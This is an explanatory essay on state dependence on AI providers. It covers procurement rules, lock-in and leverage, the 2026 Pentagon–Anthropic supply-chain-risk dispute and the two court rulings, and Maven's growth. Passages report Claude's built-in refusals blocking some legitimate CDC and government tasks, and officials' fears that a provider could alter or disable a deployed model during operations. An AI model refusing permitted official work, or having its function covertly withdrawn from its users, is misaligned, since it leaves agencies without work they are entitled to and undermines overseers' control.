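# Government dependence on AI providers for core state functions

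## What it means for a state to depend on an AI provider

A state depends on an AI provider when it cannot do some part of its work, to the standard it needs, without an artificial intelligence model that a private company owns. AI providers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that develop and supply the leading general-purpose models. Their best-known products are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that take instructions in ordinary language and produce answers, summaries, plans or code. Public bodies now use these models in military planning, intelligence, policing, benefits administration and the defence of infrastructure.

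Governments outsourced work to contractors long before AI models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing dependence on AI providers comes from that experience. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, describe AI as a second wave of outsourcing. The first wave replaced public employees with private ones, and this one replaces both with privately developed systems. They worry that a single company can now destabilise critical government functions. Others think the state still has more power than the provider, because it pays, legislates and can switch to another company. Much depends on how a particular system is used, because an army that plans strikes with a model is in a very different position from a ministry that uses one to edit documents.

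### Work that belongs to the state

A core state function is work in which the state uses coercive power, decides legal entitlements or protects the country. This includes policing, benefits decisions, intelligence and defence. US purchasing law has an older, related concept, the "inherently governmental function". *Part 2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines this as a function so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. Such a function involves either discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making government decisions. Examples include binding the United States by contract or order, and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. The definition is expressly a matter of policy, not of law.

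Agencies may not contract out such functions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives twenty examples, including conducting criminal investigations, commanding military forces, directing intelligence operations and holding hearings on a person's eligibility for government programmes. Some of the others, such as controlling treasury accounts, are not core state functions as defined above. A second list covers support work that contractors may normally do, such as analysing policy options or helping to draft regulations.

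The US government is rewriting the whole regulation, but the substance of this part has not changed. The definition is the same in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 2 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026). Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the ban remains in plainer English, with a warning that permitted support work may "cross the line". Contracting officers at the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) have used the new version since February 2026. A June 2026 proposal would move the passage to the part on service contracts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

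The rule is hard to apply to AI because giving officials "advice, opinions, recommendations, or ideas" does not normally count as an inherently governmental function. For example, choosing or rejecting people for federal jobs is on the list of reserved functions. Yet FedScoop's *OPM wants more AI use in federal hiring* reports that the US personnel office has advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not "high impact" under federal AI policy. That policy is separate from the purchasing rules, so the advice breaks no ban. But suppose a model scores 500 applicants for a post, and the manager always interviews the top ten and never looks at the rest. The manager formally makes the selection, but the model's ranking eliminates 490 applicants without anyone in government exercising discretion over them.

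Officials had already faced this problem with human contractors. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) allowed contractors to develop options as long as an official could override them. It did not allow contractor work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it pre-empted the official's decision. The official had to be able to judge the draft and consider alternatives, not just "rubber stamp" it, and agencies had to consider whether time pressure would prevent real review.

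Whether officials have the time, information and competence to reject a model's recommendation is a better test of dependence than how often they accept one. A manager who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may simply have a good adviser. Agencies must determine in writing that no reserved function is going to a contractor, with emphasis on how far the arrangement restricts officials' discretion. But they do this when they write or modify the statement of work, and officials may start habitually deferring to a model months later.

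### The chain of suppliers

An agency usually uses an AI model as part of a larger system. The AI provider trains the model, a cloud company runs it in data centres, and an integrator, such as Palantir, combines it with the government's data in a system for the agency's staff. One company may fill more than one of these roles. Goodwin and Salem point out that Anthropic's model Claude reaches federal users inside Palantir's platforms, inside Microsoft's Copilot and through Amazon's Bedrock service. An agency can therefore rely on a provider with which it has no direct contract.

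The power to interfere with the system is spread along this chain. The details depend on the contract and on who controls the servers, but the usual pattern is this:

| Party | Alter | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Retrains or replaces the model and changes what it refuses to do | Sees requests if it hosts the model or has contractual access | Withdraws the model, at once if it controls the servers |
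| Cloud company | Changes the hosting, security settings and choice of models | Sees accounts and traffic; access to content varies | Suspends the account or shuts down the servers |
| Integrator | Changes the instructions, data connections and permissions around the model | Sees users' activity if it operates the platform | Disables the platform or one of its features |
| Agency | Changes staff rules and any settings under its control | Sees its own staff's use and the results | Tells staff to stop, or ends the contract |

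A provider's power over a government system depends heavily on where the software runs. On a closed government network, the provider may be unable to see requests or shut the system off remotely, though it still decides what the next version will be like. If the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model), an agency with its own copy and hardware can keep using the model after the company stops supporting it. Of the three powers, to see, to shut off and to alter, the last is the easiest to overlook, because a new version can change how a system treats unusual cases without changing what appears on screen.

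Some links to an AI provider are also hard to detect. Programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write software for others, and Goodwin and Salem argue that nobody can reliably identify the resulting code. That would make compliance with a ban on Anthropic's products hard to verify. But Anthropic couldn't disable this software by cutting off access to Claude Code, since finished code runs without the tool that wrote it.

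### From reliance to dependence

A government can buy from a company without depending on it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy took the same view of contractors in general, saying that reliance on them was no cause for concern if officials kept the work reserved for government and managed the rest. But it told agencies to identify their "critical functions", those they need in order to perform and control their missions. For these functions, agencies had to keep enough trained employees to understand the requirements, formulate alternatives and manage the results, taking into account what would happen if a contractor defaulted.

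A government depends on an AI provider for a function if it could not perform that function to the required standard after the provider left. A tax office that drafts letters with a model relies on it but does not depend on it, because without the model the letters would only take longer. A benefits office that has let its caseworkers go, and can meet its legal deadlines only with the model, does depend on it. The required standard can also change. Once commanders expect within an hour a plan that used to take a day, going back to the old method counts as failure, even though it still works.

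Needing a type of product is different from needing one particular supplier. An agency that cannot function without a language model does not depend on any single AI provider if a rival could take over in time. In 2026, the US government announced a six-month phaseout of Claude in a dispute over permitted uses. The phaseout is some evidence that changing suppliers takes effort, but it does not show that agencies could not have managed without Claude.

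Lock-in is a related condition in which switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Switching costs are the one-off losses of money, time and performance involved in moving. A police force that dislikes its data platform but stays because transferring its case files would take two years is locked in. If the force could still police adequately on paper, it is not dependent on the platform. An agency can also be dependent without being locked in, if it could not function without its supplier but has no wish to leave.

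Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold, alter or forbid a service. An AI provider has it if a ministry drops a surveillance project because the provider would otherwise withdraw its model. In *Infrastructural Capture*, Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) describe a "privatization-dependency loop" in which agencies outsource complex work to firms with better technology and become dependent on them. This dependence gives the firms political leverage, which they use to win the next round of outsourcing. Späth and Molinero Junior think this is new. The United Fruit Company and the oil majors had great influence over US policy, but the US government never needed them to run its own administration.

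The step from dependence to leverage is the weakest part of that argument. A threat works only if the company can withstand the consequences of carrying it out and the government can't respond with equal harm. One way governments can respond is through purchasing. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), as White House budget director, instructed federal agencies on applying two principles to the language models they buy. A company that wants federal customers has reason to change its product accordingly. This gives the government leverage as a buyer, which it can have even while its own offices depend on the product.

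Mission creep is the gradual spread of an institution or product into tasks beyond those first authorised. For example, a police force might buy a tool to transcribe interviews, and within a year detectives might be asking it which witnesses to doubt. An accountability gap exists when no one can be made to explain a harm or decision, correct it or compensate for it. If a claimant wrongly loses a benefit, for instance, the caseworker might blame the software, the integrator might blame the model, and the AI provider might point to a disclaimer.

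Long supply chains make such gaps more likely. Wiley describes a proposed US provision under which an agency may be liable if it fails to make a contractor follow the Privacy Act when running a records system and the contractor's violation harms someone. The provision would not cover contractors that only design or develop the system. This division of responsibility may be sensible, but a person harmed by a design fault would need another legal basis for a claim against the designer.

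### What a contract cannot fix in advance

Economists have a general reason to doubt that better contracts can be enough to solve many of these problems. A contract is incomplete when the parties cannot specify everything that matters in terms a court could enforce. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a provider who can put effort into improving a service or into making it cheaper. A private contractor has stronger incentives than a government employee to do both, but typically cuts costs too far, because others bear the damage to quality that the contract could not cover. The paper applies the model to private prisons.

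Suppose a contractor puts effort *e* into cutting costs, at a price of 1 per unit. This saves *c(e)* but does harm *b(e)* to aspects of quality that the contract doesn't specify. The total net gain to everyone is greatest when one more unit of effort saves just enough to cover both its price and the added harm, so that *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. The contractor keeps the saving and ignores the harm, so it increases its effort until *c′(e) = 1*. In an invented example where *c(e) = 4√e* and *b(e) = e*, the best level of effort is 1, which saves 4, causes harm of 1 and costs 1, for a total net gain of 2. The contractor chooses an effort of 4, which saves 8, causes harm of 4 and costs 4. The contractor then gains 4 instead of 3, but the total net gain is zero.

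An agency buying an AI service can specify its price, uptime and score on a fixed test. Many other qualities are much harder to specify, such as how the model should treat a claimant whose circumstances nobody anticipated, or how readily it should admit uncertainty. The supplier could move the agency to a smaller, cheaper model that passes the agreed test but does worse in these respects.

The same theory also gives a reason to buy. If private firms have stronger reasons to improve quality as well as to cut costs, an agency that builds everything itself may end up with a worse service. Competition and reputation also limit cost-cutting, at least where customers can see the damage. A benefits office with no staff left to check difficult cases will not see it, which is another reason to keep some staff who can.

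Contracts can also leave it unclear which uses are permitted. AI providers set a usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model, but neither side can list every future use. When the terms don't cover a use or the two sides dispute them, the outcome depends a good deal on who controls the model and the servers.

### Why general-purpose models spread

A program that calculates pensions cannot assess asylum claims until someone pays for new code, which usually means a budget request and a contract change that somebody can object to. With a general-purpose model, an employee who already has a login may be able to add a new task by writing a paragraph of instructions. Goodwin and Salem observe that agencies typically buy AI to supply "intelligence" in general, which creates pressure to delegate more to it. They add that people tend to trust a machine's recommendations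 even when they know it may be wrong, so small extensions are hard to check. In their view, agencies then come to set real policy by configuring their tools, a matter settled through procurement without the public notice and comment that a formal regulation requires. Generality can also make it easier to switch providers, because a rival's model can often follow the same instructions, but the data connections, security approvals and staff habits built around the first model are harder to move.

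Four questions bring out where a government stands with a particular supplier:

1. How did the supplier's role grow, and did anyone with authority decide on each extension?
2. Who could stop the service, and how quickly?
3. Who answered for errors, by explaining them, putting them right or paying for the harm?
4. What would leaving cost, in money, time and lost performance?

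## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over who sets the limits

For about two years, the Pentagon used Claude under a usage policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 it told Anthropic to drop both restrictions, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude the product from procurement. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results in August and September 2026.

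### How Anthropic's role grew

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a decision on the written evidence without a trial. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the company agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

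Officials approved each of these steps, so this is a poor example of mission creep. The Pentagon also had a looser usage policy than commercial customers. By January 2026, the version that its platform partners accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

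### The demand and the ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the provider's own policy says. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

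Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

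The first objection is a claim about a product, which tests can support or refute and which may stop being true as models improve. The second is mostly a claim that the law has a gap, and it is less obvious why a supplier should be the one to fill it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that the model was insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and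 make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats inconsistent because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than she allowed, because a customer that can't readily replace a product has more reason than most to worry about the supplier's conditions. That explains why the Pentagon would fear a refusal by Anthropic, but not the fear of sabotage that Hegseth's formal case against the company came to include.

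Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phaseout. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose this ban.

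The supporting analysis, a four-page risk memo by Michael, was dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence companies.

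### What Anthropic could see, change and stop

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but Judge Lin found that the company could not do so.

Anthropic has three ways to limit what people do with Claude. It trains the model to refuse certain tasks, it runs software that detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and it writes a usage policy. On the Pentagon's systems, the detection software gave prompts (users' instructions to the model) a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The company also could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in service.

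A deployed Claude model is static, and to change it Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with benchmarks and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

This description comes from declarations by Anthropic's own executives, but it deserves considerable weight because the government could have contradicted it but changed its argument instead. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in model updates. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

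A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to rely on the customer's honesty and on what it hears from others. An Anthropic executive's attempt to find out, by questioning a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, did the company great harm. Media reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

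Michael had a stronger complaint about a meeting in December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for a company to respond. If exceptions would work that way, the Pentagon had good reason to look for another supplier.

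### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws at about the same time. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from a 2010 effort to protect military computer systems, applies to national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, applies more broadly to information technology that agencies buy. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

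| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
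| Court's view of motive | The law targets hostile, covert acts | Motive does not matter |
| Court's view of free speech | The government retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that openly insisting on a contract term is neither. She also found serious faults in the procedure. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment of Anthropic from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent discussed none. Lin concluded that officials had written the justification to fit a decision already made.

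She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Michael's own memo was some of the best evidence. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed for the majority that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but thought the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. His argument, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted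 only when Anthropic finally rejected the clause.

The timeline is less decisive than Katsas suggests. Years of advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon, but neither did the two restrictions, which had also been in place for years. In late February, a single statement made Anthropic's refusal both final and very public, so the order of events can't show which of those changes provoked the Pentagon. The language of Hegseth's post and Michael's memo is better evidence, but it supports both explanations. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and also demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

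The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed a package that included the ban on civilian agencies and the order to defence companies to stop all business with Anthropic. It is hard to see how keeping Claude out of a housing regulator's office would protect a military operation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which has a more plausible link to security. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252.

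The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before Hegseth acted. Lin thought it should have, because Michael's memo misunderstood the technology and Anthropic could easily have corrected him. The majority thought a hearing afterwards was enough. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March and considered Anthropic's response. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

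### Whether training a model counts as manipulating it

The D.C. Circuit's majority had to explain how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model it cannot access. Katsas answered that Anthropic can build restrictions into later versions, as it admits it does with Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to do. The Pentagon will need those versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

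Katsas considered this enough to create a risk that someone would "manipulate" a product and deny its function to the user. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such case and given it little weight. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. The case supports Katsas's basic point that training can block legitimate official work. It also shows why a supplier might make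 a separate government version, as Anthropic did.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes, so even if later versions of Claude contained restrictions, openly including them would not be manipulation. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not address the free speech question because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no authority to act.

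Henderson's reading fits the rest of the sentence better. It also avoids implying, as the majority's does, that every AI provider manipulates its product. All providers replace old models with new ones and train them to refuse some requests. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If the definition fits every supplier, the secretary has great freedom to choose which to exclude.

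A defender of the ruling could reply that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, had announced which lawful tasks it would not support. The Pentagon therefore had reason to expect the same limits in later models, perhaps in a form that negotiation could not remove. Testing reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because no set of test prompts covers every situation. The Pentagon can reject a new version and keep an old one, but the old one becomes a worse choice as opponents and other suppliers improve.

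This is a sound argument about dependence, because an army that needs each new generation of a model depends on the model's maker even if the maker has no access to the copy already installed. It is a much weaker argument that Anthropic would sabotage its product, but the majority read the statute so broadly that the government did not have to prove Anthropic would do so.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether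 to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban.

### Removing and replacing Claude

Many civilian agencies cut off access to Claude almost immediately. According to Judge Lin, on the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform and the federal personnel office blocked Claude for its staff. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks.

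Blocking a website is easy, however, and shows little about what staff lost. Some agencies appeared not to know how far they relied on Claude, and not to have planned for losing it. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

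Contractors had a harder time. Trade associations told the court that some member companies would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Contractors also had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that is not a defence agency. This shows that at least one system could be switched, but not how much the switch cost.

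The D.C. Circuit's majority treated the difficulty of tracing Claude as a reason for a total ban. Katsas wrote that looking into every use by every major contractor would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty, and that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead. That difficulty also makes a total ban expensive to obey, because companies have to search their subcontractors' systems as well as their own.

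The Pentagon's full removal plan was interrupted before it could run its course. Its 180 days would have ended on 1 September, but on 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which gave the Pentagon a separate legal basis for excluding Claude. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that officials and contractors were still allowed to use Claude that month. Government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

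The government also kept seeking newer technology from Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was providing for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials talked with Amodei about opportunities to collaborate. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a threat weeks earlier.

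OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order required an any-lawful-use clause in all new AI contracts, so a replacement supplier could expect to face the demand Anthropic had refused. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Because he was criticising a competitor, his description is not good evidence of what the contract contains.

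If a supplier accepts any lawful use in its contract but keeps filters or refusals in its software, its limits become harder for a customer to inspect. With a usage policy, the Pentagon at least knows in advance what the supplier objects to. Technical restrictions can also stop a task without anyone at the company deciding to, which is closer to the danger Michael described than anything in Anthropic's contract was. Katsas also counted this kind of restriction as a risk, so a supplier could accept the Pentagon's clause and still meet the majority's definition. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google evidently thought the case concerned them too, and filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic.

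Each side could hurt the other, but neither had enough leverage to make the other give way on the last two restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop them, even though it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon did not withdraw its demand, even though it risked losing a model that Hegseth admired. Its threats probably had more effect on Anthropic's customers, more than a hundred of which contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

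### Elected officials and private conditions

The government has a case even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, making this point after the April order. He said military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical concern that uncertainty arises when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

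The concern grows with the number of suppliers. A military system might combine models from several companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses and its own definition of "surveillance". Officers would then have to follow company rules that differ from model to model and that no legislature has approved.

Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei said that the company had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company held that it should not have to sell a product for uses it believed unsafe. If the maker of an aircraft part warns that the part fails under certain loads, the air force would be unwise to treat the warning as an attempt to command it. But a prohibition goes further than a warning, and once the Pentagon has heard the warning and done its own tests, it can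 reasonably say that the government should decide whether to accept the risk.

Surveillance is the harder case. An any-lawful-use clause leaves the limits to the law, but executive officials usually make the first judgment about what the law allows, and in intelligence work they often make it in secret. A supplier's refusal can bring such a question to public attention, but it is a poor permanent safeguard because the government can buy from a supplier with fewer restrictions, and a company can change its mind when it needs the money. Congress could settle the question for all suppliers by legislating how agencies may use AI to analyse information about Americans.

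The two principles can coexist as long as each side is free to leave. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor and could stop using Claude through ordinary procurement. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor in other companies' products. Lin pointed to rules that stop contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to excluded firms. But those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include some purchases of Claude. The government's worry about subcontractors was therefore more serious than Lin's answer suggests, though Michael had not mentioned it in his memo.

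Neither court had to decide who would be responsible for a wrongful killing or an unlawful search, since the dispute was about permission for future uses. An any-lawful-use clause could make responsibility clearer, because a department that insists on deciding every use for itself will find it harder to blame the supplier's policy when something goes wrong. But the supplier may have less reason to investigate how its model fails in uses it has no say over, and on the Pentagon's systems it could not see the prompts that led to the failure. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could reconstruct what happened, so they would be investigating their own conduct.

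## Maven: how an image-analysis project became a command system

Anthropic's model Claude reached military planners through the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven combines intelligence, maps, the positions of friendly forces and the tools for ordering a strike on one screen. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts watch drone video, and by September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users. The Pentagon grew more dependent on Palantir's platform while it was trying to end its reliance on Claude.

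### From drone video to a targeting platform

The deputy secretary of defense created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to supply software that could detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. The team was also to take over the department's existing AI projects in intelligence and, if the first task succeeded, to move on to "other defense intelligence mission areas". The memo therefore approved much of Maven's later spread within intelligence, but it did not approve work on commanding operations, managing supplies or planning budgets.

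Google supplied some of the early algorithms, but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. According to the national security site Lawfare, Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Maven survived both losses, probably because its early users viewed the detections in whatever software they already used to watch drone video. The source of the detections could therefore change without anyone having to learn a new system.

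The change from Google to Palantir was less direct than in the account given by *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), which says that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers five awards that the Pentagon made between September 2018 and February 2020, and none went to Palantir. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on Maven. Palantir mainly contributed a different product, a single platform for displaying video, detections and other data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed the project, began working on the platform with Palantir and other organisations in 2018, and Lawfare reports that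 Palantir's prototype largely won.

Palantir built the platform by customising software it already owned, under a research contract it won in open competition in September 2020. The 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the platform through a series of exercises. The main orders since then have gone to Palantir as the only supplier or the only bidder, so the competition for a research prototype in effect decided who would supply the finished system. The Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023) explains that the government had to buy licences to Palantir's proprietary platform to keep using Maven, because Palantir had built Maven on it.

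### Commanders used it first and officials approved it later

In May 2024 Palantir received a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to five of the military's combatant commands, which each run operations in a region or a field such as transport. The contract database HigherGov lists it as a sole-source award. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the commands had increased their use of Maven "to command and control dynamic operations" (*‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, 2025). By then Maven, which began as an aid to intelligence analysts, was helping commanders direct forces. The Pentagon announced the increase in one paragraph, and officials would not say which units would get the new licences.

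Language models came to Maven through another supplier, Anthropic. Palantir announced a partnership with the company in November 2024 to put Claude on classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Claude then powered tools that let users ask questions about their own documents, set up assistants with access to a command's information, and look up which intelligence they may share with allies. Another tool, Maven Logic, lets users build and release new functions without writing code. A command can therefore add some tasks to Maven without a new contract, so contract records understate the range of its uses.

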